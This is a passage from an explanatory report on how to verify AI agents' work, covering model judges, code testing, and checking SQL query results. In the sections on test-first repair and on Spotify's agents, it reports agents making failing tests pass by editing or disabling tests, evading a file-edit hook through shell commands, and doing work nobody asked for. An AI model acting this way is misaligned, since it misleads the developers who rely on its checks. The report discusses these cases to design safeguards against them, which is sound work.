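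Zhang's analysis explains why the same habit can help one model and hurt another. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and *H* the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is

(1 − *a*)*R* − *aH*

Revision therefore helps only if *R*/*H* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). *R* has to be more than 1.5 times *H* for a model that is right 60% of the time, and more than 19 times *H* for one that is right 95% of the time. A version of R1 distilled into a smaller model began at 79.5% on GSM8K. Revision fixed 48.1% of its wrong answers and broke 4.2% of its right ones, for a net gain of 6.5 points. With the same rates and a starting accuracy of 95%, it would have lost 1.6 points.

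Some of the large gains again seem to come from a poor first prompt. Llama-3.1-8B improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K, but its first score was only 17.4%. Command R7B, a model of similar size, scored 88.0% on the same benchmark in Silver and colleagues' experiment, so the Llama model could probably have done far better on its first attempt.

Newer models also do much of their checking before they give a first answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that Qwen3 models checked their own work unprompted in 96% of solutions and DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This leaves fewer errors for a separate review by the same model to find.

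### Model judges as general verifiers

A model judge does not have to review its own work. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to choose among several finished attempts at a task. The judge reads two trajectories and scores each out of 20. The method then averages all possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives to each, instead of taking the most likely one. If the model puts 60% on a score of 14 and 40% on 15, the result is 14.4. These fractional scores allow the method to rank attempts that are nearly tied. The method repeats the scoring several times and checks separately whether the agent met the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs show errors.

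In one test, two agents had to rewrite a slow database query so that it ran faster and returned the same rows. One waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its results with those of the new query. The other built a new database and never checked its query on the real one. A conventional judge scoring from 1 to 5 detected the difference but gave both runs the same score 88 times in 100. A finer scoring method ranked the correct run higher 77 times in 100 and the wrong run higher the other 23.

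On Terminal-Bench, the judge preferred the successful run in up to 78.3% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the judge to choose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%. A perfect judge would have reached 92.1%, so this one captured a little over a third of the possible gain. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much weaker model than the agent, and a stronger one might do better. Averaging repeated judgements can only help so much, because it removes random variation but leaves any consistent bias in place.

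These results don't show that the judge could serve as a gate, because choosing the better of two finished runs is easier than deciding whether a single unfinished one is good enough to continue. Kwok and colleagues offer a live progress score for coding agents and suggest that it can give early warning of failure. The correlation between the score and the step number was 0.85 on successful runs and 0.77 on failed ones, so the score climbed almost as steadily when the agent was failing. In Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, judges also did badly at identifying the first mistake in a run, even when they could see how the run ended.

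### Degrees of independence

A judge is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the agent. An external signal is therefore a matter of degree:

| Source of the verdict | Errors it can still share with the agent |
| --- | --- |
| Same model, same conversation | False beliefs from earlier in the run, a misread request, gaps in the model's knowledge |
| Same model, fresh context | Gaps in knowledge, habitual misreadings |
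| Different model | Mistakes common to most models, an ambiguous request |
| Model that can query the live environment | A wrong idea of what to look up, a misread result |
| Deterministic execution | A wrong expected result, especially if the agent wrote the test |

The faulty `parse_price` turns 19.99 into 1998 cents. If the agent's model has overlooked how Python rounds, a fresh copy of the model may overlook it too, though a different model might notice. A model that can run the function on a few prices doesn't need to know about rounding, because it will see 1998 in the output. A fixed test catches the error every time if someone included such a price.

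When a model checks its work in the same conversation, having written that work seems to make errors harder to correct. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) discusses the "self-correction blind spot", Tsui's (2025) name for models' tendency to correct errors in other people's text more readily than in their own. Tsui attributes this to a shortage of corrections in training data, and found that adding the word "Wait" restores some of the missing ability.

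A fresh context may help less than expected. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Song scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. Opus 4.6 scored 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the same session and 28.6% in a new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison is also weak because the reviewer in the new session did not see the original request, and the saved same-model reviews lack the raw model output, so Song could not verify them.

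Changing the model made more difference. Two reviews in fresh sessions of the original model found 42.7% of the errors, and replacing one of them with a review by GPT-5.4 raised that to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

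Other studies give stronger evidence of shared errors. Because a judge that passes its own wrong answers may just be lenient with everyone, *Verification Mirage* (2026) compared how often models accepted wrong answers to medical image questions from themselves and from other models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, it found that judges still favoured their own errors. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that better problem solvers were more likely than weaker ones to pass wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to pass those from other families. It also found that judges from another family offered the largest gains.

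Models from different developers still share mistakes. Song cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided.

By contrast, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, found that agents that attempted each task several times generally judged their own attempts better than GPT-5 did as an outside judge. The researchers suggest that a model can follow its own way of working more easily. However, they measured self-judgement only on attempts that were in fact correct, so a judge that approved everything would get a perfect score. GPT-5 may have scored worse partly because it was stricter, and a check needs to be strict about wrong work.

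### A judge that looks for itself

A judge that can query the environment gains evidence missing from the agent's account of its work. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) built such a critic from the agent's own model. The harness restores a copy of the environment as it stood after a given step and tells the critic to stop pursuing the task. The critic then uses tools to check the work against the actual state of the apps, without changing anything. It reports which requirements the agent has met, whether the agent's claims are true, and what is blocking it. If the work is wrong, the critic also writes a corrected next step. The agent receives the critique and continues.

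The researchers compared the critic with three other kinds of help: reflection by the agent, an action written by a stronger model, and advice based on a list of the agent's past failures. They tried each kind at every step except the last in each of 1,864 runs and let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 continuations. Giving any of the four kinds of help at a random step of a run that would otherwise have succeeded lowered the average score, by as much as 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 for one agent and 0.32 for the other.

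They therefore trained a monitor to decide when the critic should step in, using signs of uncertainty in the agent's output, and limited how often it disturbed successful runs. With this monitor, the critic improved the agent based on Gemma 4 in all six settings, by 0.2 to 5.6 percentage points. Advice about the agent's usual mistakes, drawn from past failures, helped more in every setting, with gains of 4.5 to 10.7 points, even though the adviser did not inspect the environment.

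Access to the environment makes a judge more independent only if the judge uses it, and the critic may not always have inspected much. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated phone apps, the Gemma critic made about three model calls per intervention. The critic based on Qwen3.6 made 1.06, so it probably gave most of its verdicts without using a tool.

### A separate grader with a rubric

Anthropic sells a version of this arrangement. A developer writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and a grader scores the agent's output against it. The grader runs in a separate context, so the agent's reasoning can't influence its scores, and it returns work that falls short for another attempt. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), this raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. Success rose by 8.4% on Word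 documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files.

These figures come from the company's internal tests. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* describes the tests as covering "structured file generation", and neither announcement gives the number of tasks or the starting scores. "Up to" means that 10 points was the best case. The agent gets a rubric, a separate judge and more attempts all at once, so any of these could account for the gain.

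A worked example in *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) shows how much the rubric may contribute. An agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars. The grader was the same model with the same tools, but it saw only the rubric and the brief. It opened every cited page and searched for each quotation. It rejected the first draft for omitting a figure for one type of electricity charge and for citing a news article for a company's losses. It rejected the second for citing a press release filed with the US financial regulator, because the rubric required an annual or quarterly report. The third draft passed.

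The agent had never seen the rubric. It had been told only to provide "named-operator economics", so the grader was partly enforcing requirements that the agent learned from the rejections. Huang and colleagues found the same flaw in the writing task. A fair test would give the agent the rubric at the start and measure what the grader adds after that. Nowicki and Bhat accept that this would help the agent target the requirements better, but argue that an agent marking its own work would not reopen its sources.

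They also warn that a grader tends to approve everything by default. If asked whether a brief "covers" a topic, it can find a paragraph on the topic and pass the brief without opening a source. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* likewise advises developers to ask whether a file has a price column containing numbers rather than whether "the data looks good".

### When to add a model judge

A model judge is worth adding when a requirement matters, code can't check it, and the agent gets it wrong fairly often. Zhang's formula can be used to work out how often. Let *R* now be the share of wrong work that the judge rejects and the agent then fixes, and *H* the share of right work that the judge rejects and the agent then breaks. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, 3% of steps after a correct step were wrong. If a judge checks every such step, *R* has to be more than 32 times *H* for the agent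 to fix more steps than it breaks. At that rate, ten steps have a 26% chance of containing an error, so if the judge reviews them together, *R* has to be only about 2.8 times *H*. A judge should therefore review a plan or a finished block of work rather than every action, although a larger block is also harder to judge.

The judge should see the user's original request, criteria written before the work began, and the work itself. It should also have read-only access to a copy of the environment. It should not see the agent's explanation of why the work is correct. If possible, it should be a model from another developer that is at least as capable as the agent.

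The judge should have to cite evidence for each criterion, such as a line in a file, a query result, or a command and its output. The harness can rerun any command the judge cites. If the judge reports that `parse_price("19.99")` returns 1998, the harness can run the function to check, and keep that call as a permanent test. A rejection that the harness can't reproduce should go to a person rather than force the agent to rewrite work that may be right. An action that nobody can undo needs confirmation from a validator or a person as well as the judge's approval.

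## Checking code by building, running and testing it

Code needs a model judge less than most other work, because a computer can run it and compare the result with what the developer wanted. Most software projects already have tools for this, ranging from a syntax check that takes milliseconds to a test of the whole application that can take an hour. An agent should run the fastest checks first, since there's no point in testing a program that doesn't compile.

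### From the cheapest check to the most expensive

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss in the price task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parse and lint | The file is valid code and follows the linter's rules | Almost any mistake in logic, such as multiplying by 10 instead of 100 |
| Type check | Functions receive and return the kinds of values they declare | Dollars in place of cents, since both can be whole numbers |
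| Build | The parts of the program fit together and their dependencies are available | Any mistake that appears only when the code runs |
| Relevant unit tests | The changed code gives the expected answers for the tested inputs | 19.99 becoming 1998 cents, if no test uses that price |
| Full test suite | Everything that has a test still works | A receipt page that has no test and now shows cents as dollars |
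| Running application | The feature works along the paths that someone tried | Unusual carts that nobody tried |

A *linter* scans code, without running it, for suspicious patterns such as a variable that the code uses but never sets. Developers can add their own rules, including ones that no general-purpose linter would have. Anthropic's example is a rule that rejects any database change that drops a column without a step to fill in the replacement data.

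Developers can also make a type checker catch more mistakes by declaring more specific types. If a Python program stores both dollars and cents as `int`, the checker accepts one in place of the other. If the developer declares `Cents = NewType("Cents", int)`, the checker rejects a plain `int` passed to a function that requires `Cents`. The developer then sees the mistake seconds after the edit, before it affects a customer's bill.

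The spacing formula from earlier, √(*c*/*p*), gives a rough idea of how often to run each check, if *p* is the share of steps with an error that check can catch. A linter that takes a hundredth of the work of a step and catches an error in 1% of steps should run after every step. A full test suite with the same catch rate that takes as much work as ten steps should run about every 32 steps.

Unit tests each check one small part of a program, and the difficulty is choosing which ones to run. Running only the tests near the edited file misses problems in code that depends on it indirectly, and running every test is too slow in a large codebase. *TDAD* (2026) presents a tool that maps these dependencies and, before the agent edits anything, gives it a list of the tests the change could affect.

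Even correct code may not be ready to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Their code often worked, but the projects could not easily have used it as it was, because it lacked tests, broke formatting rules or was poorly written. A linter can catch the formatting problems, but a person or a model has to judge the quality of the code.

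To check the running application, the agent has to use it. Claude Code's `/verify` skill builds the application, runs it and observes the change. To check a single function, the agent can run one line at the command prompt, for example to print what `parse_price` returns for 19.99. The developer Simon Willison finds that agents testing by hand this way often discover faults that the automated tests missed. For visual work, the agent can compare a screenshot with the design and adjust the page. Anthropic considers two or three rounds of this normal.

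Trying things by hand is only observing, in the sense used earlier. If the agent finds an error this way, it should turn the failing case into a permanent test, because a later edit could bring the error back.

Anthropic also advises developers to provide one command that runs a project's tests and returns an error code on failure, and to give the agent an example of normal output. The agent then doesn't have to work out how to run the tests, and the harness can run the same command itself.

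### Repairing a bug test-first

Suppose a customer reports that an item priced at $19.99 costs $19.98 at the checkout. Anthropic recommends writing the test before touching the function:

```python
def test_price_keeps_last_cent():
    assert parse_price("19.99") == 1999
```

The agent runs the test, which fails with the message `assert 1998 == 1999`. It's important to read that message. A test with a misspelled import would fail too, and the agent could make it pass by correcting the spelling, with the bug still in place. Once the test has failed for the expected reason, the agent commits it to the project's version history and the harness locks the file. Only then does the agent repair the function:

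```python
from decimal import Decimal

def parse_price(text):
    return int(Decimal(text.replace(",", "")) * 100)
```

`Decimal` stores decimal fractions exactly, so the function now returns 1999 and the test passes.

Test files are locked during a repair because the easiest way to make a failing test pass is to change the test. Anthropic suggests a hook that blocks edits to test files during the repair, or a reviewer who rejects any change that touches a test. A hook that watches only the file-editing tool will miss edits an agent makes with shell commands. The harness can catch these edits by comparing the test file with the committed copy before it accepts the repair.

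But a locked test can be wrong, like the old one that expects dollars from `parse_price`. The agent should then report that the test conflicts with the developer's request and let a person decide which to change.

The test proves the fix for only one price, although Anthropic describes a test that existed before the fix, and that the agent couldn't rewrite, as proof that the bug is gone. A repair that added the line `if text == "19.99": return 1999` would also pass, and most of the other wrong prices would stay wrong.

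### Tests that are harder to satisfy by accident

An *end-to-end test* operates the application as a user would. In the shop, it could put a $19.99 lamp and a $5.00 bulb in the cart, check out, and verify that a confirmation page appears with a total of $24.99. Osmani recommends end-to-end tests to anyone who can focus on only one type of test, because they rarely pass when the feature is broken.

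Unit tests do so more often, partly because many of them use *mocks*, stand-ins for other parts of the program that return fixed answers. Suppose an agent tests `cart_total` with a mock `parse_price` that returns 5 for a $5.00 item. The test passes because the mock repeats the agent's misunderstanding of `parse_price`, but the real function now returns 500, so customers would see totals a hundred times too high.

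An agent can also learn more from a failed end-to-end test. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Verification*, contrasts a unit test that reports only a 30-second timeout with an end-to-end test that reports the failed step, a disabled "Place order" button, and the cause, a payment form that never loaded. The comparison slightly favors end-to-end tests, since a badly written one can also time out without explanation. A pass also doesn't always mean that the whole feature works. If the test checks only that a confirmation page appears, it will pass even when the total is one cent short. Osmani acknowledges that end-to-end tests are slower and less reliable than unit tests, and recommends keeping a small set for the most valuable user tasks.

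A *property-based test* states a rule that should hold for every input, and a library generates hundreds or thousands of inputs to try to break it. One such rule is that writing an amount as text and reading it back gives the same amount. With the Python library Hypothesis, the test looks like this:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=10_000_000))
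def test_round_trip(cents):
    text = f"{cents // 100:,}.{cents % 100:02d}"
    assert parse_price(text) == cents
```

The version of `parse_price` with the rounding error fails this test quickly. The library then simplifies the failing input, perhaps down to 29 cents, the smallest amount that the function gets wrong. The repair with a special case for 19.99 also fails. Nobody had to think of rounding beforehand, which helps because agents tend to choose examples that fit their own understanding of the code. The test covers only the inputs it generates, which don't include negative prices or prices with a currency sign.

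A *differential test* runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. If the shop replaces its cart software, the harness can feed last month's real carts to the old and new versions. It first converts both totals to cents, because formatting and units would otherwise show up as differences. A cart that used to cost 2499 cents and now costs 2498 reveals the rounding error. Some differences are deliberate, such as a fix for a crash on prices with commas, so Osmani recommends keeping a list of approved changes. Differential tests suit migrations because nobody has to write down the expected answers, but they can't find a mistake that both versions make.

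### How slow and flaky tests lead agents astray

Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes fails when nothing is wrong. Osmani warns that such tests teach an agent to run them again. Suppose, for example, that a suite has 500 tests, and each fails on correct code once in 1,000 runs. The whole suite then passes on correct code only 61% of the time (0.999⁵⁰⁰). If one edit in ten really breaks something, about 78% of failed runs are false alarms.

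Rerunning the tests is a sensible response to those odds, and each time it works, the conversation contains another example of a failure that went away by itself. But some real bugs are intermittent. If a bug causes a failure in half of all runs, an agent that tries up to three times will see a pass 87.5% of the time and then build on broken code.

The harness can tell better than the agent can whether an edit caused a test to fail. When a test fails, the harness can run it several times on the code as it was before the edit. If the test sometimes fails there too, the edit probably didn't cause the failure, and the harness can set the test aside for a person to fix.

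Slow tests make failures harder to trace. If the suite takes twenty minutes, the agent tests its edits in batches, and a failure could come from any edit in the batch. Osmani recommends running fast tests during the work and heavier ones shortly before the agent commits the change.

### Spotify's background agents

Spotify uses agents to update thousands of software components without a person supervising each run. In *Background Coding Agents* (December 2025), the company's engineers describe how they check the agents' work. They worry least about an agent that fails to open a *pull request*, a proposed change for the component's owners to accept or reject. A pull request that fails the project's automated checks is worse, because an engineer has to decide whether it is worth fixing. A pull request that passes those checks but is still wrong is the worst, because such errors are hard to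 spot when reviewing thousands of changes.

The agent has a single verification tool but no information about what it runs. The harness chooses the verifiers based on the component's contents. For example, if it finds a `pom.xml` file, it runs a verifier for Maven, the Java build tool that uses that file. The verifiers format, build and test the code. Many return only the most relevant error messages, or a very short message on success, which keeps long build logs out of the model's context.

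The agent can call this tool at any time. The harness also runs every relevant verifier before a pull request can open, using the kind of end-of-turn hook described earlier. If any verifier fails, the pull request doesn't open and the user sees an error message.

In addition to these verifiers, Spotify uses a model judge that compares the change with the original prompt. It added the judge because some agents did work the prompt hadn't asked for, such as refactoring code or disabling flaky tests. A test suite doesn't protect against an agent that disables tests, because disabling them makes the suite more likely to pass.

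Over thousands of sessions, the judge rejected about a quarter, and the agent corrected itself in half of those, leaving roughly one session in eight with a change the judge would not accept. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so nobody knows how many of its rejections were mistaken or how many unwanted changes it let through. The company also says that agents without these feedback loops often produce code that doesn't work, but it gives no figures.

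### The Claude Code team's practice

The Claude Code team uses more layers of checks, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). Claude runs the tests, the build and the linter before a pull request is opened, and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh context. Some team members also chain several skills, including one that looks for bugs and one that confirms the change works end to end.

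After the pull request opens, the project's servers repeat the lint, type, build and test checks, running the tests on several platforms. Agents look for bugs in parallel, and verifiers vote on whether each reported bug is real. A separate review covers security. A failed check or an unresolved finding blocks the change. A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether the change needs zero, one or two human approvals, although changes to some parts of the code always need at least one.

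Approved changes enter a *merge queue*, which runs the checks again with the change applied to the latest shared code. This can catch two changes that work separately but not together. For example, one agent might make `parse_price` return cents while another adds a discount function that expects dollars. Each change passes its own tests, and the conflict appears only when the two are combined. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the team can quickly switch off a faulty feature.

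From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team later reverted fell by more than 40%. The lower share is encouraging, but the total number of reverts may still have risen. Twice as many pull requests at 60% of the old revert rate would produce 20% more reverts. The figures also don't show how much the checks contributed, because there was no comparison group and the models may have improved over the same months.

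The process can also run too long or lose focus. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that spent most of its effort on existing code. An attempt limit would have stopped the overnight review much sooner.

Spotify and the Claude Code team both run their strongest check at the pull request. A developer who wants the stricter order of the price task also has to add a hook that runs on each edit.

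### Agents that write more tests don't solve more tasks

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents that write more tests do better, using 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as solved if the finished code passes the benchmark's own tests. The agents used a simple harness whose prompt suggested testing edge cases but left the details to the model.

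| Model | Tasks in which it wrote a test file | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

These models differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't show that writing tests is harmful. Comparing runs of the same model is more informative, and the difference between those runs was small. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests in 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it didn't.

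The researchers then changed the prompts for four of the models. When the prompt required at least one new test file, GPT-5.2 went from writing almost none to writing them in nearly every task. It solved 359 issues with either prompt, gaining 27 and losing 27 others, while its output grew by 19.8%. Gemini 3 Pro, with a similar prompt, solved 5 fewer. When the prompt discouraged new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek solved 9 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant.

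The tests may still have made a difference. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of removing them runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, so they may have been helping. Without them, Kimi read 49% less text per issue, and the amount it read per solved issue fell from about 1.05 million tokens to 0.56 million.

The contents of the test files help explain the weak results. Most of the statements Chen and colleagues counted in them only printed a value, which can help an agent understand a program but doesn't check the value against an expected one. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 prints and 5 assertions per task.

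### Naming a technique doesn't help much either

*How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (Luu, 2026) tested whether better instructions would produce better tests. Luu had OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, write a program for the compression format Zstd under 26 prompt conditions. Most named a testing method or tool, one added nothing, and one added only "Make no mistakes". Luu ran each condition 160 times and scored the results with hidden tests.

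The plain prompt scored well above average, and no condition did much better. "Make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, but Luu attributes the difference to chance and warns against trusting the exact ranking.

Test-driven development, in which a programmer writes each test before the code that has to pass it, did poorly on Zstd and on the email protocol IMAP. On Zstd, agents using it wrote twice as many tests, but many were too easy. For example, one Zstd feature handles four streams of data, and the agents often tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed up the streams would still pass.

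Agents misused the other techniques in similar ways. Their property-based tests mostly sent random data that the program rejected as invalid before any difficult code ran. In the differential-testing runs, no agent built two full versions of the program, and some wrote the same bug into both halves of a comparison. Fuzzing means feeding a program random inputs. Only 10 of the 160 fuzzing runs gave those inputs a sensible structure, but half of those 10 runs found real bugs.

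*TDAD* reports that telling an agent to write tests first, without listing the existing tests to check, caused more *regressions* than giving no such instruction. The rate of regressions, where an edit breaks something that used to work, rose to 9.94%.

These findings don't count against writing the test first when fixing the 19.99 bug. Yossi Kreinin, whom Luu quotes, suggests that programmers who write tests before the code know less about which cases will be hard. But in a bug repair, the customer has already found the hard case and the right answer.

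### Why independent tests are different

In both studies, the same model wrote the code and the additional tests, so one misunderstanding could make both wrong. Neither study compared agents that had independent tests with agents that had none. Chen and colleagues' agents could run each project's existing tests under every prompt, including the one against writing new files. The researchers in both studies scored the finished programs with independent tests, which found errors the agents had left in. The agents didn't receive these results, so it's unknown how many of the errors they would have fixed.

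Luu is enthusiastic about testing when a person directs it. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a workflow with heavy testing and no human review that led to much better software than any review-based workflow Luu had seen. Luu admits to being biased by ten years at a company with a similar approach. In Luu's experience, agents extend a test suite reasonably well once a person has set up a good structure. Willison (2026) likewise finds that agents copy the good patterns in an existing suite without prompting.

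Spotify's verifiers mostly fit this description, since they run each component's existing builds and tests. The Claude Code team's tests are probably less independent, because Claude writes most of the team's code and presumably many of its tests. But a test written last month can't contain a misunderstanding from today's run, though it may reflect the model's lasting blind spots.

When an agent has to write its own tests, the choice of inputs matters more than the number of tests. A good input makes the correct program and the most likely wrong program give different answers. In the price task, 19.99 does this but 1,299.50 doesn't. Luu's short instructions told agents to list the areas where subtle bugs were likely, state the probable mistakes, and find inputs that would expose them. Agents given these instructions scored highest in the experiment, although they ignored parts of them and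 the lead may be due to chance.

The harness can also check whether the tests are any good through *mutation testing*, which means planting a small error in the code and running the tests again. If it swaps two of the four Zstd streams and every test still passes, the agent needs a better test. Luu's agents rarely did mutation testing properly even when the prompt asked for it, so the harness should do it for them.

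## Checking database queries by their results

A developer fixing a pricing bug can test the fix against the correct price, but someone who asks an agent for last month's sales usually doesn't have the right answer to test against. The agent writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, and at first it can judge the query only by what the database returns.

### What each response shows

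| Response | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax or schema error | The query is malformed, or it names a table or column that doesn't exist | How to fix it |
| Run-time error | The query started but couldn't finish, for example because it divided by zero | Whether the fault is in the query or the data |
| No rows, or a blank total | Nothing matched | Whether anything should have matched |
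| Rows | The query ran and found something | Whether the rows answer the question |

Only the two kinds of error clearly show that a query is wrong, and they are also the easiest failures to remove. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) had GPT-4o-mini write queries for 500 questions about a sample business database. When the model had to guess the column names, 97.6% of its queries failed to run. With the real names in the prompt and a validator for column names, only 2.6% failed. But another 174 queries, more than a third, ran without error and returned the wrong result. A retry prompted by the mismatch fixed none of them. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a current one would probably have fixed some.

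Most of the mistakes newer models make also raise no error. *AskWise* (2026) reports that two models wrote 470 queries that did not match the reference answers, and 453 of them ran without error. A model compared 100 of these with the reference queries. The tables or joins differed in 28, and the way the query added up or grouped data differed in 27. In 46, the output columns differed, sometimes only in their order.

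### A total that is too high

Suppose the online shop has three orders, worth $100, $50 and $30. All three have shipped, the first in two parcels. The developer asks for the total value of shipped orders, and the agent writes:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.id;
```

A *join* combines matching rows from two tables. This one produces a row for every shipment:

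| Order | Order total | Shipment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | A |
| 1 | 100 | B |
| 2 | 50 | C |
| 3 | 30 | D |

The first order appears twice, so the query returns 280 instead of 180. There is no error message, because the query is valid SQL.

Two short checks expose the mistake:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*), COUNT(DISTINCT o.id)
FROM orders o
JOIN shipments s ON s.order_id = o.id;
-- 4 rows, 3 distinct orders

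SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders;
-- 180
```

Four rows for three orders means the join has repeated an order. The second check adds up every order in the shop, shipped or not. Unless some orders have negative totals, the shipped orders can't be worth more than that sum, so 280 is impossible.

Both checks are worth running because two errors can cancel out. If one $100 order had two shipments and another $100 order had none, the faulty query would return $200, the same as the total for all orders. The first check would still find two rows but only one distinct order.

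The repair can go wrong too. An agent that sees 280 and 180 might switch to `SUM(DISTINCT o.total)`, which adds each different amount once. That returns 180 today. If a fourth order ships, also worth $50, it will still return 180 when the right answer is 230. A sound repair asks only whether each order has a shipment:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders o
WHERE EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM shipments s
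              WHERE s.order_id = o.id);
```

If the shop has never split an order, the faulty join returns the right total and passes both checks. *SpotIt* (2025) looks for differences that existing data hides by trying to construct a small database on which two queries return different results. In one case, one query counted two records for a patient with two examinations, while the other counted one because it removed duplicates. For queries that the shop will run every month, a harness can use a simpler method and test them on a tiny invented database that contains a split shipment, an unshipped order and two orders with the same total.

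### A report built on 280

Suppose the agent skips the checks and uses 280 in a monthly report. It divides by three orders and gives the average order as $93.33, when the true average is $60. Last month's total was $200, with no split shipments, so the report shows sales growing by 40% although they fell by 10%.

The report copies the query result correctly, and the division and percentage are right, so a reviewer has to go back to the query to find the error. If the agent has already ordered stock to meet the supposed growth, correcting the report won't undo the order.

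### Reading an empty result

When an agent's query for orders from California returns no rows, there may be no such orders, or the query may have searched for "California" in a column that contains "CA". *LLMSQL* (2025) examined WikiSQL, an older collection of questions about Wikipedia tables, and found that 49.25% of the collection's own queries returned nothing. Many failed only because the query and the table capitalized text differently. *SDE-SQL* (2025) lists other causes of empty results, including an unnecessary join that leaves no matching rows and two conditions that can't both be true.

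A query can return a result even when it matches no rows. In SQL, a sum or average over no rows is null, meaning that there is no value, while a count is zero. An agent that turns the null into a zero may report that the shop sold nothing when the query's filter was wrong. *MCI-SQL* (2026) therefore tells its model to try a different line of reasoning after a null, and to look for overly strict filters or wrong joins after an empty list or a zero count.

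OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes an agent that investigates when a bad join or filter leaves it with zero rows, then adjusts its approach. This is sensible as long as the agent can still accept an empty result as correct. *Memo-SQL* (2026) criticizes a rival system for discarding every candidate query that returned nothing. Its example is a search for customers who spent more than 1,000 on electronics at a service that has just launched, which could correctly return no rows.

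*SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) has a similar weakness. When a query comes back empty, it tries several repairs and accepts the first one that returns any rows. Suppose the question is which shipped orders are still unpaid, and there are none. A model can satisfy the rule by dropping the "unpaid" condition, which would replace the correct empty result with a list of all shipped orders.

A safer method is to test each condition separately. If the filter for California matches no customers by itself, the agent can list the values in that column and find that it uses "CA". If each condition matches some rows by itself but no row meets them all, an empty result is more believable. It could still be wrong, such as when a condition is applied to the wrong column.

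### The layers of a careful pipeline

*PV-SQL* (Tian and Zhang, 2026) combines several of these checks. Its main example is finding the three product categories with the highest percentage of California customers' orders that shipped late in 2023.

The model begins by *probing*, or running small queries to see what the tables contain. It may run up to five, and uses 2.65 on average. In the example, one probe shows that the database stores states as two-letter codes. Another shows the shipping dates and required dates, and the model concludes that an order is late if it shipped after its required date.

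Ordinary code then applies ten types of rule to extract requirements from the wording of the question. For example, "top 3" means the query must sort its results and keep three, and "percentage" means it must contain a division. The model receives these requirements, along with the findings from the probes, and writes the query.

The query then goes through three checks, starting with the one that takes the least computation. `EXPLAIN`, a command that makes the database plan a query without running it, catches syntax errors and missing columns. Running the query catches run-time errors. Finally, code checks that the query contains each required element. The first query in the example had no limit of three and no mention of 2023, so the model received both errors and fixed them. The model can make up to five repairs.

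The researchers tested the system on BIRD, a widely used benchmark of questions about databases, with reference queries written by people.

| Version, using GPT-4o | Correct answers on BIRD |
| --- | --- |
| Model alone | 52.2% |
| PV-SQL with a model judge in place of the rules | 59.1% |
| PV-SQL without repair | 61.8% |
| PV-SQL without probing | 62.1% |
| Full PV-SQL | 65.1% |

The best rival method scored 60.4%. Removing either probing or repair left most of PV-SQL's gain intact, so the two probably fix many of the same mistakes. Replacing the rules with a model judge gave a lower score than having no repair at all. The judge may have rejected correct queries, which would make the model rewrite them. The rules rarely reject correct queries, since 99.4% of BIRD's reference queries satisfy them. Tian and Zhang achieved this by leaving out requirements that code couldn't recognize reliably.

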